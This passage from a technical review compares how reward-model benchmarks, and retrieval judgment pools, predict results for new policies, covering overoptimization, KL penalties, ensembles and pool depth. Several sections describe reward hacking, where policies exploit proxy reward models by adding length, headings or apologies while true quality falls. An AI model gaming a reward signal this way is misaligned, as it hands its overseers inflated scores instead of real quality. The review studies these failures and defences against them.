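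4. Use each reward model to improve Llama 3 8B Instruct, once by best-of-1,280 and once by PPO with no penalty for drifting.
5. Compare the result with what the true reward model would have achieved.

The last step uses the ratio

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)},$$

where J is the average true reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy improved with the imperfect reward model and π* is the one improved with the true reward model. If the true reward model raises the average from 1 to 3 and the imperfect one raises it from 1 to 2.5, the ratio is 0.75. Wen and colleagues call the performance gap regret, and they used this ratio to estimate it, although a higher ratio means a better result.

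Accuracy on RewardBench had a Spearman correlation with this ratio of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Kendall's tau was 0.66 and 0.47, respectively, so ranking by accuracy put about 83% and 73% of pairs of reward models in the right order. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results.

Wen and colleagues then kept the RewardBench prompts but replaced the responses with those from one model at a time. The policy they were improving was Llama 3 8B.

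| Source of the test responses | Correlation, best-of-N | Correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (the policy) | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |
| Original RewardBench mixture | 0.753 | 0.610 |

The policy's own responses gave the worst predictions for best-of-N and the best for PPO. Neither result is firm. Resampling the test responses typically moved the correlations by about 0.04, which is also the size of the policy's lead over the original mixture under PPO. The PPO runs also add noise. Elsewhere, Wen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.48 instead of 0.61 for what should be the same reward models, again with no drift penalty.

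This design could hardly have detected pool bias, so the result is little evidence against the lesson from retrieval. All ten reward models shared the same base model and training responses. They differed only in how many labels the researchers had flipped at random, and random flips should make a reward model worse on every kind of output. No reward model was good on Mistral's responses and bad on Llama's, so a test on either would rank them in much the same order. The retrieval experiments that made bpref look reliable by discarding judgments at random had the same weakness.

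A calculation by Wen and colleagues makes the assumption explicit. Suppose that a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and let d be the share of a gain in score that is a real gain. Then d = σ_r²/(σ_r² + σ²), where σ_r² is the variance of the true reward and σ² that of the noise. They computed the matching accuracy numerically, but it also has a simple form:

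$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}.$$

At 75% accuracy, half of any gain in score is real, and at 90%, about nine tenths is. This assumes that errors are equally large on every kind of output, in which case a developer would need to know only the accuracy. Pool bias violates this assumption because the error depends on how much an output resembles the judged ones. Even with randomly flipped labels, some of the best-of-N results were far from the predicted curve.

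The quality of the test responses affected the correlations more than their source did. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results most closely when the test paired middling responses with poor ones, and PPO results most closely when it paired very good responses with middling ones. Wen and colleagues think this is because PPO changes the policy more, so it mostly produces responses that the true reward model ranks highly. A benchmark for PPO may therefore need outputs like those of the policy after training, which samples from the starting policy do not provide.

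The choice of prompts also mattered, at least for best-of-N. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other four categories. Under PPO, even accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with results on mathematics.

### From one preference data set to another

For real reward models, the prompts, responses and judges all change together. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the combined effect in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* by training reward models on one preference data set and testing them on others that were also supposed to measure helpfulness. The figures below are for reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained on each data set's original labels.

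| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

A developer who saw only the HelpSteer3 reward model's 79.3% accuracy would not know that it was right on just 61.0% of Anthropic's pairs. With Qwen3 8B as the base model, the corresponding figures were 79.2% and 58.4%. Across both base models and the data sets for helpfulness and harmlessness, reward models were on average 5.2 percentage points less accurate when trained on a different data set from the one used for testing. For helpfulness alone, the average drop was about 8.4 points, which implies a drop of only about two points for harmlessness.

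Le and colleagues mainly studied whether a strong model can learn from labels supplied by a weaker one. With the simplest training method, those labels lowered scores on unfamiliar data sets by a further 1.2 points. Changing the data set therefore lowered scores more than using the weaker model's labels did.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of unfamiliar responses from the effects of different prompts and labels. The preferred responses average 56 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3, so their style differs. But the HelpSteer3 prompts are also more than three times as long, and the datasets were labeled differently. People chose between two responses for Anthropic, several annotators gave graded preferences for HelpSteer3, and GPT-4 rated the responses for UltraFeedback. A reward model may fail on Anthropic's pairs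 partly because Anthropic's annotators wanted something different.

Reward models with nearly equal benchmark scores can also produce very different training results. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out reasons before choosing a response. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks, including 88.5 and 87.9 on a version of RewardBench 2 with two responses per prompt. Lai and colleagues used each one to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The policy's reward rose steadily both times, but its results on separate tests improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

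They blame bad reasoning, because when RRM-32B chose the right response in RewardBench 2, its stated reasons failed to match a reference explanation 37% of the time, compared with 20% for Qwen3-14B. A reward model might prefer a kind and useful answer because of its bullet points, and a policy can learn to add bullet points without becoming kinder or more useful. This explanation is plausible, but two reward models are too few to establish it. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same family as the policy, so the advantage that Malik and colleagues found for matched reward models would explain the result equally well.

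### The missing comparison

None of these studies isolates how a benchmark's pool of judged responses affects its predictions for a policy whose outputs are not in that pool. Razin and colleagues came closest by changing only the responses in the training data, but they did not vary the benchmark in the same way or use human labels. Wen and colleagues varied the benchmark's responses, but all their reward models had learned from the same outputs.

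A direct test would combine the two designs. Researchers would train reward models that differ only in which policies' outputs they learned from, then build several benchmarks from different policies' responses to the same prompts. They would use each reward model with a policy that had contributed to none of the training sets, and check which benchmark best predicted human judgments of the results. To show the direction of any bias, some of these judgments would have to compare the new policy's outputs with other policies' outputs, as in a leave-one-family-out test.

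## Experiments in which training moves a policy away from the judged outputs

A policy can become novel even if it supplied every judged output. After enough training against a reward model, it writes text unlike anything the judges saw, and it tends to move toward outputs that the reward model overrates.

### How selection finds overrated outputs

Suppose 99% of a policy's outputs are ordinary. Their true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The other 1% are of an odd kind that the judges hardly ever saw. Their true quality is −1, but the reward model gives each of them a 5. Best-of-N then works as follows:

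1. If none of the N outputs is odd, the method returns the best ordinary one, whose quality rises with N.
2. If one of them is odd, the method returns it, because an ordinary output almost never scores 5.
3. The chance of drawing an odd output is 1 − 0.99^N, which also rises with N.

| N | Chance of an odd output | Average score of the returned output | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
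| 1 | 1% | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.25 | 1.36 |
| 64 | 47% | 3.60 | 0.76 |
| 256 | 92% | 4.83 | −0.71 |

During training, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls below its starting point. It would be hard to predict this decline from a benchmark, because the reward model correctly orders about 98% of random pairs of the policy's outputs.

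Suppose instead that the odd outputs are excellent, with a true quality of 5, but the reward model scores them at −1. A batch of 16 still contains at least one of them 15% of the time, but best-of-16 almost never returns one. Someone who judged only the returned outputs would be unlikely to learn that the policy can write them. Experiments that optimize a policy and then judge its outputs can therefore detect a reward model that scores unfamiliar outputs too high much more easily than one that scores them too low.

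### Gold rewards that rise and then fall

The standard experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgments would have cost too much, so the experiment used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people.

1. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs from the policy, with a tenth held out for testing.
2. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
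3. They optimized the policy against each proxy, by best-of-N or by PPO without a drift penalty.
4. The gold model scored the results.

They measured how far the policy had moved by the KL divergence from its starting point. For best-of-N this is log N − (N−1)/N, or 1.8 for N = 16. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

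Here α governs the early gain and β the later decline. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for this curve from results up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than guessing.

Because the gold reward fell, the proxy's errors can't have been what Wen and colleagues' calculation assumed, normally distributed noise of the same size on every output. Under that assumption, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score, though the increase is smaller than in the proxy score, so optimization could waste effort but never lower the expected gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better among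 the judged outputs, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This is an interpretation, because they never varied which policy's outputs the gold model labeled. The gold model is also not a person, and a policy could exploit human judges in ways this design can't show.

The same pattern has appeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for length did not fix overoptimization in these methods and may have made it worse. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026),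 reward models that reason before they judge have an advantage on validation tasks, but it shrinks during policy optimization and often reverses.

### Why low error on the judged outputs is not enough

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show that a reward model can fit its training data closely and still lead to high regret, which is the gap in true reward between the best possible policy and the one that training produces. To see this for a single prompt, let the true rewards r lie between 0 and 1, let r̂ be the reward model's estimate of r, and let D be the distribution that the judged outputs came from. The reward model's error is then the average of |r̂ − r| over D.

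1. Take a bad policy whose outputs have a total probability below ε under D.
2. Let r̂ equal r everywhere except on those outputs, where r̂ is 1.
3. The average error is below ε, because no single error exceeds 1 and errors occur with probability below ε.
4. No policy scores higher under r̂ than the bad one, so training can settle on it, and its true reward may be close to zero.

The argument requires that the error be an average over the judged distribution D, that some bad policy produce only outputs that are rare under D, and that the reward model be able to overrate those outputs. The second condition fails if every output has a probability of at least δ under D. An average error of ε then allows an error of at most ε/δ on any one output, and a regret of at most 2ε/δ. This bound is too loose to be useful for language, because with 10³⁰ versions of one short answer, δ can't exceed 10⁻³⁰.

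The theorem shows only that a disaster is possible, since the errors in real reward models are not chosen to do the most damage.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study an average case instead of the worst one. In their model, the qualities of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Comparisons therefore reveal nothing about a response that appears in none of them, and the best guess is that it is average. A policy can gain only by choosing among the compared responses. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K from the starting policy, the gain is at most

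$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only 38%. Letting K grow much beyond log(pM) brings no further gain and risks overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well. They trained no new policy and only selected or reweighted samples from the policy that had supplied the comparisons. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about outputs that this policy would almost never produce.

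### Retraining the reward model for the current policy

Collecting more judgments of the first policy's outputs may not make a reward model more accurate on a later policy's outputs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why. A reward model of limited size can't match human preferences on every output, so training finds the compromise that works best on the outputs in the data. Similarly, the straight line that best fits the curve y = x² has a slope of 1 for x between 0 and 1, and a slope of 5 for x between 2 and 3. No amount of data from the first interval will produce the second line. In statistical terms, a reward model fitted to the first policy's outputs is an inconsistent estimate of the one that best fits a later policy's outputs. The argument assumes that the reward model is too simple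 to match human preferences exactly. If some setting of its parameters did match them, training on unlimited data from the first policy could in principle find that setting.

Their remedy reuses the old comparisons. After training the policy for a while, they retrain the reward model with a weight on each comparison:

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_i(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_1(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_1(y^-\mid x)},$$

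where π₁ is the policy that wrote the responses and π_i is the current one. If the current policy is twice as likely to write each response, the comparison counts four times as much. They then train the policy further, now penalizing drift from π_i instead of π₁. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response. The last column is for three rounds of policy training, with a retrained reward model in the second and third.

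| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large, but the reweighting may have caused little of them. In a further test with one run per method, ordinary training reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Keeping the original reward model and moving only the reference point of the drift penalty reached 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement. The weights were also nearly equal, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 to stop a few comparisons from dominating. A comparison whose responses had become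 a million times more likely therefore counted at most 1.4% more than an unchanged one. The results are better evidence for letting a policy move in stages than for the inconsistency argument, although just weakening the original penalty did not match the full method.

The weights also require the probability that π₁ gave to each judged response. A developer who sampled from a known model can look this up, but someone using a public data set with responses from dozens of models, or from people, usually can't. Weighting also can't supply missing comparisons. The formula is always defined, because every language model gives every text some probability, but Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight.

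### Caution as a way of scoring unfamiliar outputs

Most defenses against overoptimization mark unfamiliar outputs down. They are the counterpart of counting unjudged documents as non-relevant, though the markdown comes in degrees. With a KL penalty, an output earns

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

so it loses reward as it becomes more likely than it was under the starting policy π₀. The policy that does best under this rule gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β).

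Suppose π₀ is a million times less likely to write a new kind of answer than a familiar one. For the two to become equally likely after training, the new answer must score higher by β log(10⁶), or 13.8β. With β = 0.1, that is 1.38 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges would choose the new answer 80% of the time at that gap. If they would choose it only 70% of the time, it remains less likely than the familiar answer, even though it is better and the reward model scores it correctly. The required margin depends on how improbable the new answer was at the start, not on whether anyone has judged it.

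Penalizing distance from the starting policy may not help much. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. At a given distance, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this could depend on the training settings.

An ensemble targets uncertainty more directly. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models and gave each output either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a multiple of their variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both rules from one formula,

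$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the average runs over the rewards that the output might plausibly deserve. A very large β gives the ordinary mean and a very small one gives the worst case. If an output deserves 1 or 3 with equal probability and β is 1, its cautious reward is 1.57. A familiar output that certainly deserves 1.8 would beat it, although the unfamiliar one is better on average.

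Taking the lowest score has a similar drawback. If five reward models make independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest score is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true reward. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on familiar outputs and 1 on unfamiliar ones. The lowest score then underestimates familiar outputs by 0.23 on average and unfamiliar ones by 1.16, so an unfamiliar output has to be better by 0.93 to get the same average score.

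Both cautious rules improved average quality. When Coste and colleagues deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among people, both rules prevented any decline under best-of-N, up to N = 12,500, and final gold rewards were about 75% higher than with a single reward model. Under PPO, the ensembles also needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent the decline. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final result considerably.

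The five reward models learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random initialization and data order. They could easily share an error that comes from the pool, in which case taking the lowest of their scores would not protect against it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, note that combining reward models does not fully eliminate reward hacking.

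None of these averages shows what happened to outputs that were both unusual and good. A policy can improve on average while training removes its best rare outputs. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) warns that too much pessimism has this effect, because it underestimates high-quality policies and training then excludes them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a measured example from Bu and colleagues, in which two corrections for length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

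Some developers reward novelty instead of penalizing it. *Creative Priming* (2026) multiplies a response's quality score by how much it differs from other responses to the same prompt and, optionally, by how far it is from what the untrained model would write. But a reward model still supplies the quality score, so a good response that it scores too low gets little reward.

### Are unusual good outputs underrated?

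A direct measurement would compare human judgments of unusual outputs with the reward model's scores for the same outputs. The closest research is on predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) summarizes a 2024 finding by Wataoka and colleagues that LLM judges score easily predicted text higher than human raters do. These judges penalize unusual text relative to human ratings, but they are prompted LLMs, not trained reward models.

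The evidence for reward models is more fragmentary. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored single tokens as responses to short prompts and compared the scores with how common the words are in English. Common words scored significantly higher in all ten reward models when the prompt asked about the "best" thing, and in seven of ten when it asked about the "worst". A general bias toward pleasant words can't easily explain the second result. But a single rare word is very different from an original essay, and nobody had established that the rare words were good answers.

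*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether whole responses from 24 language models receive higher reward when they are typical of one model's style. It links this effect to the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which are common in preference data, and warns that reward models may reward a recognizable style. That would disadvantage a policy with an unfamiliar style, unless the familiar styles are better. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) gives examples of reward models missing high quality in literary or specialized writing, but five selected cases can't show how common this is.

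Nik Khah and Bahreini's own experiment makes it less likely that training a model on preferences automatically turns it against unusual writing. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training and had the model from each stage write short stories and judge which story in a pair was better. Training made the stories more predictable. Surprise per token, measured with a model from the other family, fell by 7% to 9% in one family and about 24% in the other. But the judges' estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by less than one percentage point, and the data rule out growth of more than about five points even for the pairs that differed most. One of the final judges leaned toward the less predictable story. The study used only ten prompts and no human ratings, so it can't show whether any judge's taste was right.

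Part of any penalty may also come from the judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite evidence from Zhang and colleagues (2025) that human preference data favors familiar text. A reward model that perfectly reproduced this preference would have no pool bias, but it would still penalize an original policy. Collecting judgments of more varied outputs would not fix that, because the same people would rate the new outputs lower.

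There is far stronger evidence that reward models overrate unfamiliar outputs than that they underrate them. Gold rewards fell when policies were optimized against proxy reward models of many sizes, using both best-of-N and PPO, and researchers have identified many of the features that cause overrating. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models chose the more structured response 89.5% of the time and were miscalibrated in more than half of cases on vague or jargon-filled responses. But optimization favors outputs that the reward model overrates, so these experiments were unlikely to find underrated ones. The imbalance in the evidence is therefore a weak guide to which error is more common among unfamiliar outputs that nobody has selected by score.

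The two errors may also concern different kinds of novelty. Extra length, more headings and repeated apologies are familiar features taken too far, and a reward model that learned to score them highly in moderation will tend to score them highly in excess. An original argument or an unusual prose style has features that the reward model never learned to value, so these may not raise the score. This is an inference, but if it is right, the same reward model could overrate a policy trained against it and underrate a good one developed elsewhere. A KL penalty restrains the first policy by penalizing every departure from the starting point, including any that would bring it closer to the second.

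## How many items to judge per query or prompt

Retraining and cautious scoring work with existing judgments. Someone still planning a judged set can choose whether to spend the budget on many items for a few queries or a few items for many queries. *One-Shot Labeling for Automatic Relevance Estimation* (2023) gives the usual arguments that judging more queries covers more kinds of information need and makes it easier to show that two systems differ, while judging more items per query makes the set easier to reuse on later systems.

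Kutlu and colleagues (2017) note that earlier research largely favored shallow judging, in which few items are judged per query. The evidence for this approach is good when every system contributed to the pool, but much weaker when a system did not contribute.

### More queries with shallower pools

A system's score varies a lot from query to query, so comparing systems on only a few queries gives noisy results. Sanderson and Zobel (2005), in *Information retrieval system evaluation*, studied how reliable such comparisons are and concluded that assessors should judge more topics in less detail. They also objected that earlier work comparing precision at 10 with MAP had ignored how much judging each measure needs.

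Cormack and Lynam (2007), in *Power and Bias of Subset Pooling Strategies*, measured random error and bias separately. Kendall's tau mixes them, because it counts a swapped pair of systems in the same way whether chance or a systematic error caused the swap. Their method has four steps:

1. Take between 25 and 249 topics from TREC's 2004 Robust track, and cut the pools to a smaller depth.
2. Compare every pair of systems on the reduced data with a paired t-test.
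3. Compute power, the share of pairs that differ significantly at the 5% level.
4. Compute bias, the share of those significant differences that point the opposite way from the gold standard.

If 80 of 120 pairs differ significantly and two of those 80 differences are in the wrong direction, power is 67% and bias is 2.5%. Cormack and Lynam treat bias as negligible when it is well below the 5% error rate the test already allows.

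For the same number of judgments, MAP over many topics with shallow pools had substantially more power than MAP over fewer topics with deep pools. It also had more power than precision at k computed from pools of the same depth. Move-to-front pooling, which favors runs that have recently supplied relevant documents, had about the same power as pooling the top k documents from every run, but less bias.

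However, the gold standard was itself a TREC pool, so the study could not detect bias from relevant documents missing from both the deep and shallow pools. It therefore provides little evidence about a system that returns documents unlike those in either pool.

### Two ways to spend 2,000 judgments

Suppose an evaluator scores systems by the share of relevant documents in their top five results, and the difference between two systems' scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across queries. Ten judgments per query are enough to cover the top five results of two systems, and a hundred are enough to cover those of at least 20.

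A later system is better than a pooled one by 0.04. With the large pools, 5% of the later system's top-five results are unjudged, and with the small pools, 40% are. In both cases a fifth of the unjudged documents are relevant, but the evaluator counts them all as irrelevant.

| | 20 queries, 100 judgments each | 200 queries, 10 judgments each |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of a difference | 0.045 | 0.014 |
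| Chance of detecting a lead of 0.04 between two pooled systems | 14% | 81% |
| Later system's loss from missing judgments | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Later system's average measured lead (true lead 0.04) | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Chance that it looks significantly better | 10% | Almost zero |
| Chance that it looks significantly worse | 0.4% | 81% |

For the pooled systems, the shallow design is clearly better. For the later system, the deep design seldom leads to any conclusion, and the shallow design usually leads to the wrong one. With 2,000 queries at the same shallow depth, the wrong conclusion would be practically certain, because extra queries shrink the random error around the measured lead but do not reduce the loss of 0.08.

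The figures for the small pools are realistic: they are close to those for TAS-B on TREC-COVID.

### What a deeper pool changes

*NTCIR-7 ACLIA IR4QA Results based on Qrels Version 2*, by Sakai, Kando and colleagues, compares two sets of scores for a Chinese and Japanese search task at NTCIR-7, a 2008 evaluation in Japan. For the first set, the organizers used judgments of the top 30 documents from each run, plus lower-ranked documents for some topics. For the second, they used judgments of the top 100 for every topic.

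| Document language | Relevant documents per topic, first judgments | Relevant documents per topic, depth 100 | Kendall's tau between the rankings by AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 97.8 | 169.8 | 0.859 |
| Traditional Chinese | 55.4 | 90.7 | 0.963 |
| Japanese | 86.8 | 110.1 | 0.973 |

For Traditional Chinese, the number of known relevant documents grew by 64% and the ranking of runs hardly changed. For Simplified Chinese, it grew by 74% and about 7% of the pairs of runs changed order. The first judgments had also inflated the scores of the Simplified Chinese runs, presumably because average precision divides by the number of known relevant documents, which was too small. The high tau for Japanese is weak evidence for stopping at depth 30, since the assessors had already gone deeper for many of those topics.

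Judging more items per topic can also increase statistical power. Two Simplified Chinese runs that did not differ significantly in AP under the first judgments differed at the 1% level under the later ones. Sakai and colleagues thought the extra work was worthwhile, but they did not test whether spending the same effort on new topics would have helped more.

Every run in that comparison could contribute to the pools. In *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics*, Lu, Moffat and Culpepper instead ran leave-out tests on shallow pools. They used a collection of news articles and two sets of topics for ClueWeb, a large collection of web pages. The table shows the average changes in AP and rank.

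| Collection | Pool depth | AP lost without one run | AP lost without a group of related runs | Change in rank without the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 10 | 1.3% | 4.4% | 1.8 places |
| ClueWeb, 2009 topics | 12 | 23.3% | 48.8% | 9.6 places |
| ClueWeb, 2010 topics | 20 | 17.5% | 42.7% | 5.4 places |

The 2010 web pools were twice as deep as the news pools, but leaving out a group still lowered its scores by almost ten times as much. Measures that focus on the first few results did only a little better. Part of the difference may be that only 32 and 21 runs contributed to the web pools. But assessors were also still finding many relevant documents when judging stopped. More than a quarter of the new web documents they read between depths 4 and 10 were relevant. Buckley and colleagues found the same crowding at a much greater depth in AQUAINT. Lu and colleagues say there is no good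 rule of thumb for choosing a pool depth, because the right depth depends on the number of relevant documents, the size of the collection and the variety of the contributors.

In a small teaching experiment, adding documents to the pools changed scores less as the pools grew. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (Urbano, Marrero and colleagues, 2012) scored 24 student-built search engines on 20 topics, using pools drawn from Google and 12 configurations of two standard search tools. Growing the pools from 20 to 25 documents per topic changed the students' AP scores by 6.9% on average, and growing them from 95 to 100 changed the scores by 0.9%. The experiment makes the pools look better than they should, because the student systems searched only documents that were already in the pool for some topic and so could not find anything really new.

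### Deep measures on shallow pools

Shallow judging also limits how far down a ranking an evaluator can usefully score. Lu and colleagues cut the pools for the 2010 web topics to depth 10, scored only the top ten results of each run, and noted which pairs of runs differed significantly. They then scored the runs to rank 1,000, counting unjudged documents as irrelevant. AP still detected 78% of those differences and reversed about 2%. Rank-biased precision with φ = 0.8, which gives little weight to lower ranks, detected 98% and reversed none.

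Deleting the unjudged documents made AP's results even worse. AP computed to rank 400 on these condensed lists detected only 45% of the original differences and reversed 16%. But on the news collection, which had pools of depth 100, AP computed to rank 1,000 preserved nearly all of the differences detected at rank 100.

Lu, Moffat and Culpepper (2017), in *Can Deep Effectiveness Metrics Be Evaluated Using Shallow Judgment Pools?*, tried to correct the scores instead. Their method estimates the value of an unjudged document from statistics for its rank, then adjusts for how much topics differ in their number of relevant documents. It gave rankings close to those from many more judgments. But the estimate is another prediction q′ and has the same weakness as the others: it will be wrong for a novel system whose documents are much better or worse than other systems' documents at the same rank.

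### Responses per prompt

Preference data often have only two responses per prompt, which is about as shallow as judgments can be. There is some precedent for this in search. *Impact of Shallow vs. Deep Relevance Judgments on BERT-based Reranking Models* (2025) cites a 2009 study in which Yilmaz and Robertson found shallow judgments more cost-effective than deep ones for training systems to rank documents.

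Wen and colleagues' result for testing reward models at first looks like the opposite. They treated one reward model as the ground truth in an artificial setting, built test sets with two and with five responses per prompt, and checked how well accuracy on each predicted the results of optimization. The table gives the Spearman correlations with their reported spread.

| Test set | Best-of-N | PPO |
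|---|---|---|
| Two responses per prompt | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Five responses per prompt | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |

The gains are smaller than the spread for two responses, so a single test set with two responses could easily do as well as one with five. Changing the measure had a similarly small effect. Mean reciprocal rank and nDCG, two retrieval measures, did not clearly improve on accuracy. The best alternative, a rank correlation called ξ, reached 0.677 and 0.688.

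Because the five-response test sets also contained more responses in total, Wen and colleagues fixed the total and varied how the responses were divided among prompts. Having more responses per prompt was still generally better, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew.

This comparison favors depth because pairs multiply faster than responses. A set of m responses to one prompt contains m(m−1)/2 pairs:

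- 2,000 responses spread over 1,000 prompts give 1,000 pairs.
- 2,000 responses spread over 400 prompts give 4,000 pairs.

The stand-in reward model labeled the extra pairs for free, but people would charge to label them. A retrieval assessor who marks each document separately produces no extra pairs, which may be why the retrieval studies reached the opposite conclusion.

In a further test, Wen and colleagues measured annotation effort by the number of pairwise comparisons. They simulated an annotator who sorts the responses to each prompt and sometimes chooses wrongly. When two responses differed by 0.5 reward points, the annotator would prefer the better one 73% of the time. Under best-of-N, more responses per prompt still helped, but when the number of comparisons was limited, the benefit shrank quickly as responses were added. Under PPO, more responses per prompt brought no significant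 benefit.

Sorting five responses gives ten ordered pairs but takes up to seven comparisons, even with the most efficient method, so much of its advantage over judging a single pair disappears. With 2,000 comparisons, evaluators can judge one pair on each of 2,000 prompts or sort five responses on each of about 285. Sorting yields about 2,850 ordered pairs, only 1.4 times as many, from a seventh of the prompts. Some of those pairs are inferred from other comparisons, so one wrong choice can put several of them in the wrong order.

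The reward models differed only in their randomly flipped labels, so these results concern random error, not pool bias. They can't show how many responses per prompt a developer needs to judge to avoid bias against a novel policy.

### More samples or more policies

Going deeper into a search engine's ranking always brings up different documents, but sampling a policy again may produce the same answer in slightly different words. Suppose a policy takes a certain approach to a problem once in a thousand attempts. A hundred samples have only about a 10% chance of including it. If another policy takes that approach half the time, two samples from it have a 75% chance. More samples from one policy don't add much diversity, so an evaluator worried about novel policies would do better to judge outputs from other sources.

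In Carterette and colleagues' retrieval experiment, adding sites to the pool also helped unseen systems more than going deeper into one site's results. The nearest equivalent for reward models is the half-and-half mixture of training pairs that Razin and colleagues tried. The added variety had almost no downside, but the researchers knew which policy to add. Anyone preparing for policies that don't exist yet can only choose sources that differ from one another and hope that the next policy resembles one of them.

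The conflict between breadth and variety is probably milder for reward models than for search collections. A developer with 20 source policies and 2,000 comparisons could give each prompt two responses from different policies and change the pairing from prompt to prompt. Each policy would then supply 200 responses, and each of the 190 possible pairings would appear about ten times. Although each prompt would have only two responses, the reward model could learn about all 20 policies because it applies what it learns on one prompt to others. An answer key can't transfer information this way, so if only two policies answered a prompt, its key contains only material from their responses, however many policies answered the other prompts.

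## Estimating scores from a random sample of judgments

When judges read a random tenth of a set of items, the unread items will on average contain the same share of good ones, so the judges can estimate the number of good items in the whole set. A random sample of a pool can therefore represent the whole pool, but it gives no information about a novel system's results outside the pool. To cover those, judges can take a random sample of the novel system's own results.

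### Inferred average precision

Yilmaz and Aslam (2006), in *Inferred AP*, start from the fact that average precision is the average outcome of a random experiment:

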